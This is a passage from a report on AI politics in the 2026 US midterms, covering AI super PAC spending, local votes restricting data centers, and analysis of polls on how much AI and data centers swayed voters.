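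A few primaries are better evidence that the money mattered. Representative Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, narrowly survived a primary challenge from the left after a Public First super PAC spent more than $1.6 million to support her. In Illinois, Melissa Bean won a Democratic primary with more than $1 million in support from Leading the Future, though crypto and pro-Israel groups also helped her. Leading the Future spent even more, $1.4 million, on Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost his Illinois primary.

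Bores lost, but two legislators with similar records won election to the House with Public First's backing. Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California had both written important state AI laws.

### The retreat after the primaries

Leading the Future had $31 million left in July, and Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) suggested that its biggest spending might lie ahead. By October 26, the super PAC had spent $27.4 million on primaries but only $7.4 million on general-election races, and it still reported about $34 million in hand. Sledge calculated that AI super PACs had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races.

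Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors campaign money, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people disliked data centers and AI. That may be part of the explanation, but Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler reported in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Public First also largely withdrew from general elections, even though polls favored its position. Leading the Future considered primaries a better place to build candidates' name recognition and influence their views on AI. A few million dollars also make less difference in November, when the parties and other donors spend far more.

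The largest exception was South Carolina. In September Leading the Future announced $2 million in support for Republican Senate candidates in four states that usually elect Republicans. Senator Darline Graham's race in South Carolina then became competitive. American Mission and a closely linked super PAC, Building the Future, spent $4.8 million on her. She lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024.

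Leading the Future was also losing donors. Brockman had planned to give another $25 million but backed out after many OpenAI employees objected to the campaign against Bores. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor it had named, said through a spokesperson in October that he would not give again. Brockman seems to have given in to pressure from colleagues, not voters, so technology workers may be able to weaken such a group without winning an election.

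The Bores race also encouraged opponents of the industry to organize. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC founded in June to counter groups like Leading the Future, spent at least $1 million on campaigns against Flint and Representative Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, both of whom lost. It spent another $300,000 supporting Angela Gonzalez-Torres, who beat Gomez. Many other Republicans lost that year besides Flint, so the Gomez race is more informative for a movement that wants to threaten incumbents in both parties.

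### What the winners did with the support

Leading the Future could not be sure that the winners it backed would support its positions. Ben McAdams, the Utah Democrat in the ad about MAGA, was one of its main beneficiaries. After winning his race, he called for "federal guardrails" and said that AI could cure cancer but could also "destroy our kids." He may still vote with the group on preemption, since federal guardrails are compatible with the national framework it wants.

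Byron Donalds broke more clearly with Leading the Future, which spent more than $2 million on ads supporting him for governor of Florida. He won, but he came out in favor of state AI regulations that the group's donors opposed.

The group can still benefit from access to such politicians, because it mostly needs them to block or weaken bills. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate.

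## Votes against data centers

AI super PACs seldom mentioned AI in their ads, but in 2026 dozens of towns voted directly on the data centers that run it, and almost all of them chose restrictions. These were the clearest electoral victories of any campaign connected with AI, though most voters seem to have been concerned about electricity, water and noise rather than the pace of AI research.

### Why people organize against data centers

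Data centers are easier to oppose than AI training, because few people know where a company trained its model and fewer could name an official with the power to stop the training. A data center has a visible site, often farmland at the edge of a town, and residents may see the plans before construction starts. A typical AI data center uses as much electricity as 100,000 homes, according to AP's *Voters’ Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers Looms* (2025). Many also need water for cooling, and their fans and generators make noise. The developer usually needs approval from a city council or county board, whose members live nearby, hold public meetings and may have won office by a few hundred votes.

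In an August survey of 1,000 American adults published by The Conversation (2026), 65% opposed building data centers in their communities, as did 52% of Republicans. Asked why, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed distrust of AI or the AI industry.

Those answers may understate how much AI matters. Voters who expected AI to do more harm than good opposed a local data center, while those who expected it to help were more open to one, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Someone who dislikes AI may still talk about water at a zoning hearing, because a zoning board can consider water.

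Electricity bills give people who live far from a data center a reason to object to it. Utilities spread much of the cost of new power plants and power lines across all their customers. Analysts told AP that customers from Illinois to New Jersey were already paying billions of dollars to supply power to data centers, including some not yet built.

### From Georgia's utility commission to local ballots

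In Georgia, voters elect the Public Service Commission, which sets the rates of the state's main electric utility, Georgia Power. In November 2025 two Democrats, Peter Hubbard and Alicia Johnson, each won more than 60% of the vote and unseated Republican commissioners. Democrats had not won a statewide election for state office there in nearly two decades, according to WIRED's *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025). Hubbard said voters' main concern was affordability, with data centers "a very close second."

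Georgia Power had raised its rates six times in two years, and the average household was paying $175 a month. The company wanted to spend another $15 billion on generating capacity, mostly to supply data centers. But part of the earlier increases had paid for two new nuclear reactors that ran years late and billions of dollars over budget. Atlanta, a heavily Democratic city, also elected its mayor that day, which probably increased Democratic turnout. The result shows that voters would punish regulators over electricity bills, but not how many of them blamed data centers.

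In April 2026 residents of Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted 2,710 to 1,371 to require voter approval before the city creates a tax district worth more than $10 million, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. Cities use such districts to pay for development out of future property taxes. The new rule did not stop a 1.3-gigawatt data center for Oracle and OpenAI that was already under construction in the city. Business groups had sued to prevent the vote, and city officials said they "largely agree" with the groups' concerns. A judge allowed the vote but warned that a court could later invalidate the result, according to Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026).

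That spring Maine's governor, Janet Mills, vetoed a statewide moratorium on data centers. According to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, communities then turned to local ballot measures instead. In June, voters in Monterey Park, a city of 60,000 near Los Angeles, banned data centers by 86% to 14%. The ban blocked at least one project that was nearly ready for construction, according to CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026).

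### What the November measures did

*Data Centers on the Ballot* (National Law Review, 2026) counted 41 local measures in 10 states on November 3, and voters favored new limits or requirements in 40 of them. Totals differ by source, but every count includes only one win for the industry. *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (FOX 2 Detroit, 2026), which used Redbud Consulting's tracker, reported a result of 44 to 1. *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping* (Common Dreams) reported 43 out of 44, and the Ohio Capital Journal found 47 measures, two of them still uncounted.

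The totals differ partly because organizations define a data center measure differently. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) includes votes on zoning and on agreements with developers, as well as advisory questions. There are also more measures than towns. Ohio had 21 measures in 18 communities, because Wilmington voted separately on four pieces of land.

No state voted on a statewide ban, although some headlines and summaries suggest that some did. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) describes local votes, and the "outright ban" in Ohio that The Conversation mentions applied only in individual communities. The table sorts the Ohio measures using results from WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026).

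| Kind of measure | Number in Ohio | Vote against data centers in Ohio | Examples in other states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban, usually above a power limit | 11 | 61% to 82% | Alhambra, California; Edgewater, Florida |
| Temporary moratorium | 0 | | A 180-day local moratorium in Maine |
| Vote on a particular site or agreement | 5 | 79% or more | Boulder City, Nevada |
| Voter approval for large projects | 1 | 54.6% | Janesville, Wisconsin, for a site where a project would cost over $450 million |
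| New review or financial conditions | 3 | 53% to 87% | Harwood, North Dakota (failed) |
| Advisory question | 1 | 87% | Communities in Illinois and New Jersey |

Most of Ohio's bans allow data centers that use up to 25 megawatts, enough electricity for roughly 20,000 homes. Urbana set its limit at 7.5 megawatts, and Hubbard banned data centers of any size. WVXU also lists complete bans in Granville and Upper Sandusky, but Angela Huffman, who helped organize the Upper Sandusky campaign, wrote that the amendment there applies only to data centers that use more than 25 megawatts.

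Rules that covered large developments in general were less popular than measures aimed at data centers. The three Ohio measures with the least support were general rules in Sprigg, Grove City and Monroe Township. The measure in Harwood, a town of about 800 residents with a data center project already in progress, would have required extra review of large industrial projects, including data centers. According to *Voters rejected AI data centers in dozens of communities* (Trish, 2026), local leaders persuaded voters that restrictions would reduce the town's revenue.

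Opponents of data centers won 40 of 41 votes, but that rate can't be applied to American towns in general. More than half of the measures came from citizens' petitions, according to Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), so votes took place mostly where opponents had already organized. Some opponents also failed to get a vote. In Joplin, Missouri, they collected about 2,800 of the 5,000 signatures they needed, and in Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that residents could not hold a referendum on tax incentives for a data center.

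The petitions needed few signatures, which helps explain why volunteers could succeed. Upper Sandusky required 212 valid signatures. The organizers first submitted 192, went out again hours before the deadline, and finished with 229. Conserve Ohio, a volunteer group, drafted the Upper Sandusky amendment and supplied similar texts to other towns.

### Two bans in detail

Trenton, a small city north of Cincinnati, voted on Issue 17, a charter amendment that prohibits building data centers over 25 megawatts within city limits. Neighbors had gathered signatures for it after learning of two much larger projects. Amazon wanted to build a 1,000-megawatt data center on land the city planned to annex, and the property company Prologis was building a 250-megawatt one in Trenton's industrial park.

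City officials said the projects would let them suspend one of the city's property taxes for a year, give residents 30% off YMCA memberships and send millions of dollars to local schools. A group with money from Prologis and the Ohio Chamber of Commerce canvassed and ran ads against the ban. The ban, Issue 17, passed with 80% of the vote. It blocked the annexation for Amazon's project but left the Prologis project's future uncertain, according to WVXU's *Trenton votes to ban data centers* (2026).

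The campaigns to label genetically modified food lost most of their early lead once opponents began advertising. Trenton's campaign did not, probably in part because residents already had specific projects to judge. Unsure voters tend to reject initiatives, but they may also have helped this one, because a yes vote meant keeping the town as it was.

The second ban is in Ottawa, Kansas, where a developer proposed a 300-acre data center in 2024. Residents founded Ottawa United in May 2026 and petitioned for an ordinance to ban data centers that use more than 25 megawatts from the city for ten years. When the city commission took no action, two residents sued, and in October a judge ordered a vote. Voters passed the ordinance by 71.85% to 28.15%, according to O'Shea Becker's *Citizen-led effort ends in landslide win for Ottawa hyperscale data center ban*.

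The city had already ended its contract with the developer, so the vote did not cancel the project. But it prevented the commission from approving another one soon, because only voters can change the ordinance for the first ten years. Jessica Christopher, a Republican who wrote the ordinance, suggested building a 25-megawatt data center in Ottawa and others in nearby towns so that the towns would share the burden. That plan could still allow the same total capacity.

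### Politicians who supported data centers

The recalls in Piqua, Ohio, are some of the clearest evidence that officials can lose their seats over data centers. In November 2025 the city commission approved a $1 billion data center for Meta through an emergency vote, which let it skip the usual three readings. A year later residents recalled three commissioners, including the mayor and vice mayor. At least 70% voted to remove each of them, while 67% voted to ban large data centers, so a few voters probably objected more to how the commission had acted than to data centers. Urbana's voters removed their mayor on the same day.

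In the state races, data centers were one issue among many. Texas governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, said in 2025 that his state would be the "epicenter of AI development." In 2026, as opposition grew, he announced that Texas would stop issuing permits for new data centers. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that the watchdog group Public Citizen found the state was still issuing some permits, and that officials then shut down the automatic permit system.

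Abbott's Democratic opponent, state representative Gina Hinojosa, called the halt a pause "in name only" and promised a moratorium on construction. She won and will be the first Democratic governor of Texas since the 1990s. Abbott had won by 11 points in 2022. But Texas attorney general Ken Paxton, another Republican who had turned against data centers, also lost his race for the Senate, and Democrats did well across the country.

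Abbott's change of position is therefore better evidence of the voters' influence than his defeat is. He gave up a policy he had promoted a year earlier, presumably because he thought it would lose him votes. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican campaign manager who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that Abbott might have done better by acting earlier and more firmly, but that the size of his defeat made it hard to say he would have won.

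In Georgia, Keisha Lance Bottoms ran partly on a moratorium on data centers and won the governorship, which Republicans had held for more than two decades, according to Reuters reporting summarized by Free Press Journal. Georgia was closely divided before 2026, so a good year for Democrats could have been enough to elect her.

Sherrod Brown made data centers a central issue in Ohio's Senate race. His ads called Jon Husted, the Republican incumbent, "the face of data centers" and criticized him for supporting tax breaks for their developers. The Republicans' Senate campaign committee had warned that the issue was hurting Husted. Brown won 50% to 45.1%. He had lost by less than four points in 2024, when Trump carried Ohio by 11, so he would probably have been competitive in 2026 even without the issue.

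In the CBS exit polls, most Republicans did not want a data center in their area, but Republicans still mostly voted for Republican candidates. Ohio's local measures let Republican voters reject data centers without voting for a Democrat. The Conversation found that opponents of data centers were more likely to favor Democrats for Congress after accounting for party and ideology. The issue may have won votes for Democrats, or Democratic voters may have adopted their candidates' position. Adam Kovacevich, of the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, dismissed attempts to call the midterms a data center election as "wish-casting."

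Ohio also elected a Democratic governor, Amy Acton, who proposed a conditional moratorium until legislators added rules for large projects. Austin Baurichter, an organizer of Conserve Ohio, objected that this would leave the state "open for business" and said his group would accept nothing less than a full 12-month halt. Conserve Ohio is also collecting signatures for a 2027 constitutional amendment to ban data centers over 25 megawatts statewide. WVXU's *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (2026) reported that the group had about 150,000 signatures in November. It also reported that record turnout had raised the number required, which is 10% of the votes cast for governor, from 413,387 to more than 459,000.

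### The effect on frontier AI

Opponents of nuclear power could reduce the industry's output by blocking sites, because a reactor has to connect to its customers' grid. AI companies have more freedom in where they build, since a model trained in another state or country works just as well for users in Ohio. The November bans apply only within individual communities, so a developer can look for land elsewhere. Analysts told Reuters that projects might shift between states, and the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian research group, cited Google's announcement of a $15 billion data center expansion in Malaysia.

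Companies can't always relocate a data center, because a large site needs land, fast connections and a lot of electricity, and residents of the next state may object too. New York's legislature passed a one-year moratorium on new data centers of 20 megawatts or more in 2026, according to the Rockefeller Institute. Days after the midterms, Trump threatened to penalize American companies that build data centers abroad. Such penalties would leave companies fewer ways to avoid restrictions at home.

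The new rules may also have little effect on projects that already have approval. Many states protect vested rights, which let a developer who met the old rules build even after the rules change. WVXU reported that Ohio projects with permits or under construction would largely continue. Piqua said it did not know whether the ban affected Meta's data center. A developer is suing Urbana over earlier restrictions and has offered the city $50 million to allow its project. If Urbana keeps fighting the lawsuit, it could owe more than $100 million, according to WYSO's *Across Southwest Ohio, voters pushed back against data centers* (2026).

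Estimates of blocked investment can overstate the effect of local opposition. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, estimated that opposition blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects between May 2024 and March 2025, and $98 billion between March and June 2025. The second figure covers eight blocked projects and nine delayed ones. More than a sixth of it comes from a single $17 billion development near Atlanta, which was on hold under a 180-day moratorium. Opposition grew, but so did the number of projects to oppose. A company may also build a blocked project somewhere else, and the estimate would still include it.

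Texas could matter more than all of the November ballot measures together. GLJ Research expects about a quarter of the data center capacity due to open in the United States by 2030 to be there, according to the same Reuters reporting. If the new national capacity arrived at a steady rate over four years and Texas stopped all construction for one year, the country would have 94% of the planned additions at the end of the period and reach the full amount about three months late. The real delay would probably be shorter, because this example assumes that no Texas project has vested rights or moves to another state. Hinojosa would also need the legislature to pass her moratorium.

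Better algorithms would reduce the delay further. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, developers could make up for a 6% shortage in less than a month. The estimate is uncertain, and a severe shortage might slow this progress because researchers need computing power to test new algorithms. AI companies could also protect their largest training runs by using less computing power for other work.

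### Bargaining over sites

Supporters of siting limits can reply that the limits are useful even if they don't stop AI. Companies need permission from many local and state governments, and each one can ask for something in return. Infrastructure for America, a data center industry group, responded to the November votes with a voluntary pledge to be transparent, invest in communities and avoid straining local power and water, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026). Brad Tietz of the Data Center Coalition, another industry group, said companies needed to build trust with communities before starting construction.

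So far, companies have offered money, lower taxes and promises about electricity and water, but not more careful testing of models or delays in training them. A town has little use for promises about AI safety and no staff to enforce them. A governor or state legislature could demand both local benefits and safety duties, but only if voters or advocates asked for the safety duties. Many of the residents who created the bargaining power don't want a deal. Baurichter said he never wanted anyone to move another shovelful of dirt for a data center. A safety group that offered to support new sites in exchange for stricter rules on AI could lose allies like him.

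The Cato Institute accepts that communities should decide whether to allow data centers. It objects to using local votes to justify a national ban, as Senator Bernie Sanders has done, arguing that a ban would harm innovation and involve the federal government in local land use. It also warns that towns will lose investment and that small and medium-sized technology companies may not find enough computing capacity. The Ohio Chamber of Commerce makes a similar economic argument, saying data centers supported 69,600 jobs in the state in 2025, including construction jobs.

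Cato's warning about smaller companies is plausible. National Law Review expects rents at existing data centers to rise as new ones become harder to build. The largest AI companies can pay those rents or use sites they already own, so a shortage would affect startups and ordinary businesses before it slowed the companies training frontier models.

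## How much AI counted in the November 2026 midterms

Each local data center measure covered one subject, but voters had many to weigh in the elections for Congress on the same day, November 3, 2026. Democrats won both houses in a year of expensive gasoline, a war with Iran and low approval for President Trump, so it is hard to tell how much AI contributed.

Poll results differ widely on how much AI mattered to voters. In the exit poll, 23% of voters called AI and data centers crucial to their vote, and another 33% called them a major factor. According to the Cato Institute, fewer than 1% of respondents in an October New York Times/Siena poll considered them the most important issue in deciding their vote for Congress.

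### What the polls asked

Both results can be accurate because the exit poll counted everyone who gave AI a high rating, while the Times/Siena figure counted only people who put it above every other issue.

Other polls fall between the two. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported AP-NORC and Gallup results, and UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections* described Gallup's sample. Voters also picked a single issue in two earlier surveys, Puck's *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) and Navigator Research's *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines* (2026).

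| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Question | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit poll | November 3 and the weeks before | Thousands of voters | How big a factor was each issue? | 23% crucial, 33% major |
| Pew | September 28 to October 4 | Registered voters | How important is each of 16 issues to your vote? | 44% very important |
| AP-NORC | October 8 to 12 | 1,119 adults | Which issues are among the most important in your vote? | 35% |
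| Gallup | October 1 to 19 | 1,057 registered voters | How important is each of 11 issues to your vote? | 30% extremely important |
| Puck | July | Voters | What is the most important issue facing the country? | 2%, or 4% with second choices |
| Navigator Research | May 5 to 14 | 1,500 likely voters in competitive House districts | What should be the top priority for Congress? | 1% |
| Times/Siena | October | Voters | What is the most important issue in your vote for Congress? | Under 1% |

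A voter can rate one issue highly without rating any other lower. The "very important" percentages that Pew Research Center published for its 16 issues add up to 823, so the average voter called about eight of them very important. AI received about 5% of those answers. Most of AI's support disappears when voters can choose only one issue. If every voter ranked AI third, behind prices and the war, none would name it as the most important issue, even though all of them might call it very important.

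The strength of the wording also affects the results. In Pew's survey, 84% of voters called the economy "very important", but only 50% in Gallup's called it "extremely important". AI ranked 11th of 16 issues in Pew's survey and tenth of 11 in Gallup's, though the Gallup rank makes AI seem less important to voters than it was. In that survey, AI scored 30% and climate change, which ranked last, scored 29%, with a margin of error of about four points.

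The wording of the AI question also differed between polls. The exit poll combined AI with data centers, so a voter angry only about electricity bills could call the combined issue crucial. EconoTimes described Gallup's item as data center construction, while the Cato Institute described it as AI and data centers. In September, Emerson College asked about AI regulation and found it among the most important factors in people's votes, according to NDTV's *US Midterms*.

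NDTV also described an open-ended Pew question about what voters most wanted candidates for Congress to discuss. 
Some 29% named an economic concern, and government ethics came second with 9%, so AI must have come lower.

Still, 91% of adults considered AI guardrails important in a late-September Quinnipiac University poll, according to EconoTimes. Less than half that share told AP-NORC that AI was among the most important issues in their vote.

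Poll questions that allow only one answer give the best estimate of the number of single-issue voters. That estimate is probably low, because a voter who likes two candidates almost equally can choose between them based on their fourth most important issue. The exit poll's 56% is a far worse estimate because it includes everyone who cared about AI but would have voted the same way if it hadn't been an issue.

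### Why Democrats led among AI voters

According to the Cato Institute, voters in Ohio, Texas and Mississippi who called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor were more likely to favor the Democratic candidate. CBS News concluded from a similar pattern that opposition to data centers had "benefited Democratic candidates," but the pattern doesn't show this, because Democrats can lead among such voters even if AI changes nobody's vote.

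An example with 1,000 voters shows why. If they split as the country did in a July poll, Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing*, 530 would support the Democrats, 420 the Republicans and 50 neither party. In Pew's survey, 54% of Democratic supporters and 34% of Republican supporters called AI very important. Those shares would give 286 Democrats and 143 Republicans, a lead of two to one. The lead would be the same even if all 429 had chosen their party because of gasoline prices.

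Part of that lead is the national one. Democrats had 56% of the two-party vote in this example and 67% among voters who called AI very important, so only the 11-point difference has anything to do with AI. They also led among most other groups of concerned voters. *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (Knox, 2026) reports that they had the edge on every issue except immigration in NBC's exit poll.

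The remaining difference could mean that worries about AI led people to vote for Democrats, or that Democrats became more worried about AI. A voter who had already decided to support Sherrod Brown in Ohio, for example, would have seen months of advertisements about data centers and might then have told a pollster that the issue was crucial. Political scientists call it reverse causation when the choice of candidate produces the opinion.

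Anger at the party in power can have a similar effect, because angry voters tend to call many issues important. In Gallup's poll, Democrats rated most issues as more important than Republicans did (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). Trump had also defended data centers in public, saying that Americans who wanted to live in "squalor" should not have one, as The Conversation reported. People who disliked him for other reasons therefore had another reason to dislike data centers.

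### Trump, the war and prices

Trump's approval rating in the exit polls was 38%, on track to be the lowest for any president in a midterm, according to CBS News (2026). About six in ten voters called him a factor in their vote for the House. In July, 42% of registered voters told Pew Research Center that they saw their vote as being against him, about twice the share who saw it as being for him.

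More voters cited the war with Iran than AI. In Hot Air's *What the Exit Polls Say About Why Republicans Lost* (2026), a conservative commentator reported that 74% of voters called the war a crucial or major factor, and that 62% of those voters chose Democrats. The war also raised fuel prices. Gasoline averaged $4.29 a gallon on October 24, up from about $3.06 in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *From affordability to AI, the Issues driving the US Midterms* (2026). Hot Air cited an NBC report that the price on November 3 was the highest ever on an election day.

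About nine in ten voters called the cost of living a major factor, and about as many said the same of government corruption. Most voters said inflation had caused them at least moderate hardship over the past year, according to the AP Voter Poll, a survey of more than 100,000 people described in WHYY's *Democrats won back support from 5 key groups* (2026). These concerns could have produced a Democratic victory even if AI had not been an issue. CBS News (2026) noted that just over half of voters had an unfavorable view of the Democratic Party, which suggests that many people were voting against Republicans more than for the Democrats' program.

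The timing fits this explanation, though not perfectly. Democrats already led by 11 points in Emerson's July poll and in an earlier survey, Siena Research Institute's *New York Times/Siena National Survey of Registered Voters* (50% to 39%), so the fall campaign over data centers can't have created that lead. But opinion on data centers had started to change well before July. Americans were evenly split on them in September 2025 and had turned against them by the 2026 campaign, according to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026). Data centers became unpopular in the same months as prices rose and the war dragged on, so national trends alone cannot separate their effects.

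### Evidence that comes closer to a cause

In The Conversation's August survey, 48% of people who opposed data centers planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. Much of that gap reflects party membership, because Democrats were more likely to oppose a local data center (76%) than independents (67%) or Republicans (52%).

In an electorate with 40% Democrats, 40% Republicans and 20% independents, those rates would make Democrats 47% of data center opponents and Republicans 32%. If Democrats and Republicans all voted for their own party and independents split evenly, the election would be a tie, but Democrats would still lead by 15 points among data center opponents. The Democrats' general advantage that summer could explain the other eight points.

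Opponents of data centers still favored Democrats after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. But the researchers did not say how large the remaining difference was, or list opinions about Trump, the war or prices among their controls. A Republican who had become unhappy with Trump might both oppose data centers and plan to vote for a Democrat.

A candidate-choice experiment could rule out reverse causation, which the survey model cannot. Researchers show people pairs of invented candidates and assign each candidate's positions at random, for example on data centers, taxes and abortion. If candidates who support strict AI rules win more often, the position must be the reason, because chance determined who held it. Such experiments tend to exaggerate the effect of issues that voters would hardly notice in a real campaign, but they are still much better evidence than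 asking people what mattered to them.

Pew's question about political leaders is a simpler version of this, without random assignment or competing issues. Among registered voters, 61% said they disliked leaders who supported building data centers nearby, and only 8% said they liked such leaders. This is good evidence that supporting a data center makes a candidate less popular, but not that it loses the candidate many votes.

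Comparing districts could also help. Miller and colleagues listed Democrats who campaigned on data centers and won, including Rebecca Cooke in Wisconsin and three House candidates in Pennsylvania. But Democrats who said little about data centers also won, so researchers would need to compare these results with those in districts that voted similarly in 2024 and where the Democrat did not use the issue. Even a larger swing in the districts where Democrats used it might not be due to the campaign, because candidates would have raised the issue most where data centers were already unpopular.

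Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas had made data centers a central issue. In exit polls, 55% of Ohio voters and 57% of Texas voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor, according to the Cato Institute. The national figure was 56%, and even in Mississippi it was 53%. If the two campaigns had persuaded many people that AI was important, the figures for Ohio and Texas should have been clearly higher than elsewhere. The similar figures suggest that most voters had formed their views from national news or their own experience, although state exit polls are too imprecise to detect a small difference.

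The exit polls and surveys do not isolate AI's effect on anyone's vote. They are consistent with AI shifting the vote by several points in some races, but also with it having almost no effect.

Vote counts could miss part of the effect because candidates changed their positions. PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* reports that members of both parties were increasingly opposing data centers by the fall. If a Republican and a Democrat both promise limits, a voter who cares only about data centers has no reason to switch. The vote counts would then show no effect, even though fear of losing votes had changed what both candidates promised.

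### How many switchers could decide a race

In a race that a Democrat won by three points, the issue of AI changed the outcome only if more than 1.5% of voters chose the Democrat because of it and would otherwise have chosen the Republican. The threshold is half the margin because each switched vote takes one from the Republican and adds one to the Democrat. The table gives the numbers for a House race with 300,000 voters, of whom 69,000 called AI crucial, the same share as in the national exit poll.

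| Winning margin | Share of all voters who must have switched | Number of switchers | Share of those who called AI crucial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | More than 0.5% | More than 1,500 | 2.2% |
| 3 points | More than 1.5% | More than 4,500 | 6.5% |
| 10 points | More than 5% | More than 15,000 | 21.7% |

If 1% of the 300,000 voters in this race considered AI the most important issue, that would be 3,000 people. Half of them could decide a one-point race by switching candidates. Even if all 3,000 had switched to the Democrat, the margin would have changed by only two points, so deciding a three-point race would also require switches by people who considered another issue more important. That is plausible, because only 4,500 of the 69,000 voters who called AI crucial would have had to switch. A ten-point race is much harder to attribute to AI, because more than a fifth of those 69,000 would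 have had to switch.

Brown won his Senate race in Ohio by 4.9 points. The issue of AI and data centers decided the race if about 2.5% of voters supported him because of it and would otherwise have voted for Jon Husted. That is about one in 22 of the Ohioans who called the issue crucial or major. Brown may well have had that many, but the exit poll had no question about whether voters had switched.

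These are net figures, so any voters who moved toward Republicans because they wanted more data centers would cancel out some of the switchers, though there were probably few such voters. When Pew's survey asked about leaders who supported local data centers, 43% of voters disliked them "a lot" and 3% liked them "a lot." Unlike on abortion, almost all the strong feeling is on one side, so legislators lose few votes by opposing data centers.

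AI could have decided some close seats, but it is very unlikely to have decided who won the national vote. For AI to account for an 11-point Democratic lead like the one in July, at least 5.5% of all voters would have had to switch to the Democrats because of it. That is several times the share who named AI as their most important issue in any of the polls above.

### How far AI has become a partisan issue

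If people who care about AI all end up in one party, they will lose most of their influence in general elections, as climate voters have. Pew found a 20-point gap on AI between the parties' supporters, which suggests that this has started to happen. But more than half of that gap could come from Democrats being more worried in general that year. Supporters of Democratic candidates gave higher ratings to 12 of the 16 issues. On average, 59% of them called an issue very important, compared with 46% of supporters of Republican candidates.

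AI is a far less partisan issue than climate change, and a third of Republican supporters called it very important. Some of them may want less regulation, but their answers about data centers suggest that many do not. They disliked leaders who supported building data centers nearby by 44% to 14%.

Republicans and Democrats were also both concerned about AI's effects on the environment, according to a September poll described in PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026).

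Republican voters seem to differ from Democrats mostly in how strongly they feel about data centers. Among Republican supporters, 26% disliked pro-data-center leaders a lot, compared with 58% of Democratic supporters, and another 42% of Republican supporters had no preference. That may be why most Republicans who opposed local data centers in the exit poll still voted for their party.

Those Republicans matter to an AI movement out of proportion to their numbers, because most Democratic AI voters already vote for Democrats and can't switch to them. In the example with 1,000 voters, about 110 would be Republican supporters who dislike pro-data-center leaders a lot. If one in ten of them switched, the margin would move by 2.2 points. Some may have had no need to switch in 2026, because many Republican candidates had distanced themselves from unrestricted data center construction before the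 election, according to The Conversation.

Trump could still make the issue more partisan. Levy (2026), in *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand*, described him as perhaps the industry's biggest booster. If Republican voters come to see supporting data centers as loyalty to the president, their opposition may weaken, as Republican concern about the climate did. Republican voters' opinions in November 2026 suggest he had not yet persuaded most of them.

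### What each side made of the result

People who wanted stricter AI rules described the election as a victory. Alex Bores told Miller and colleagues that an alliance with the worst parts of the AI industry was "just kryptonite for a campaign." Brad Carson, a leader of Public First, expected AI safety to be a litmus test for candidates in 2028. He also said Senator Darline Graham's defeat in South Carolina showed that being pro-data center "can't help you." But the state had moved sharply toward Democrats along with much of the country, so her defeat is weak evidence about AI.

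Others thought the election was mainly about Trump. CBS News called it "clearly a referendum" on him, and Adam Kovacevich, whose trade group represents technology companies, dismissed the idea that it was a data center election. Those companies benefit from this view, because legislators who accept it have less reason to regulate them. Hot Air, a conservative site with no obvious stake in AI policy, attributed the Republicans' losses to the war, inflation, immigration enforcement and corruption, and did not list AI.

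Some Republicans who work with technology companies did think AI had hurt their party. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist who helps lead her firm's technology practice, told Miller and colleagues that it was "certainly a factor" in turning voters away. She said the argument about beating China "did not resonate at all" in places where Republicans needed it. Her view deserves some weight because it is awkward for both her party and the industry, though she relied on the same polls as everyone else.

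In the spring of 2026, only 6% of senior congressional staffers expected AI or data centers to be among voters' three most important issues, while 93% named inflation and the cost of living, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026). The share naming AI or data centers was similar in both parties, at 7% of Democratic staffers and 5% of Republican staffers.

About four in ten voters wanted new AI laws to be a high priority for the new Congress, compared with eight in ten for lowering the cost of living, according to National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war*. After the election Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the House progressives, called the results an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake." Casar was already a critic of the industry, so his statement is weak evidence that the election changed anyone's mind. It would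 be better evidence if a legislator who had supported the industry changed position.

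## Campaigns and candidates calling for a pause or a ban on superintelligence

Most candidates who campaigned on AI in 2026 talked about data centers, utility bills or children's safety. Only a few groups and candidates asked voters to help stop frontier AI development. A pause did well in polls, and two Michigan candidates who supported one won seats in Congress. But neither made a pause the center of his campaign, and one endorsed it only after his primary.

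### Protests, briefings and advertising

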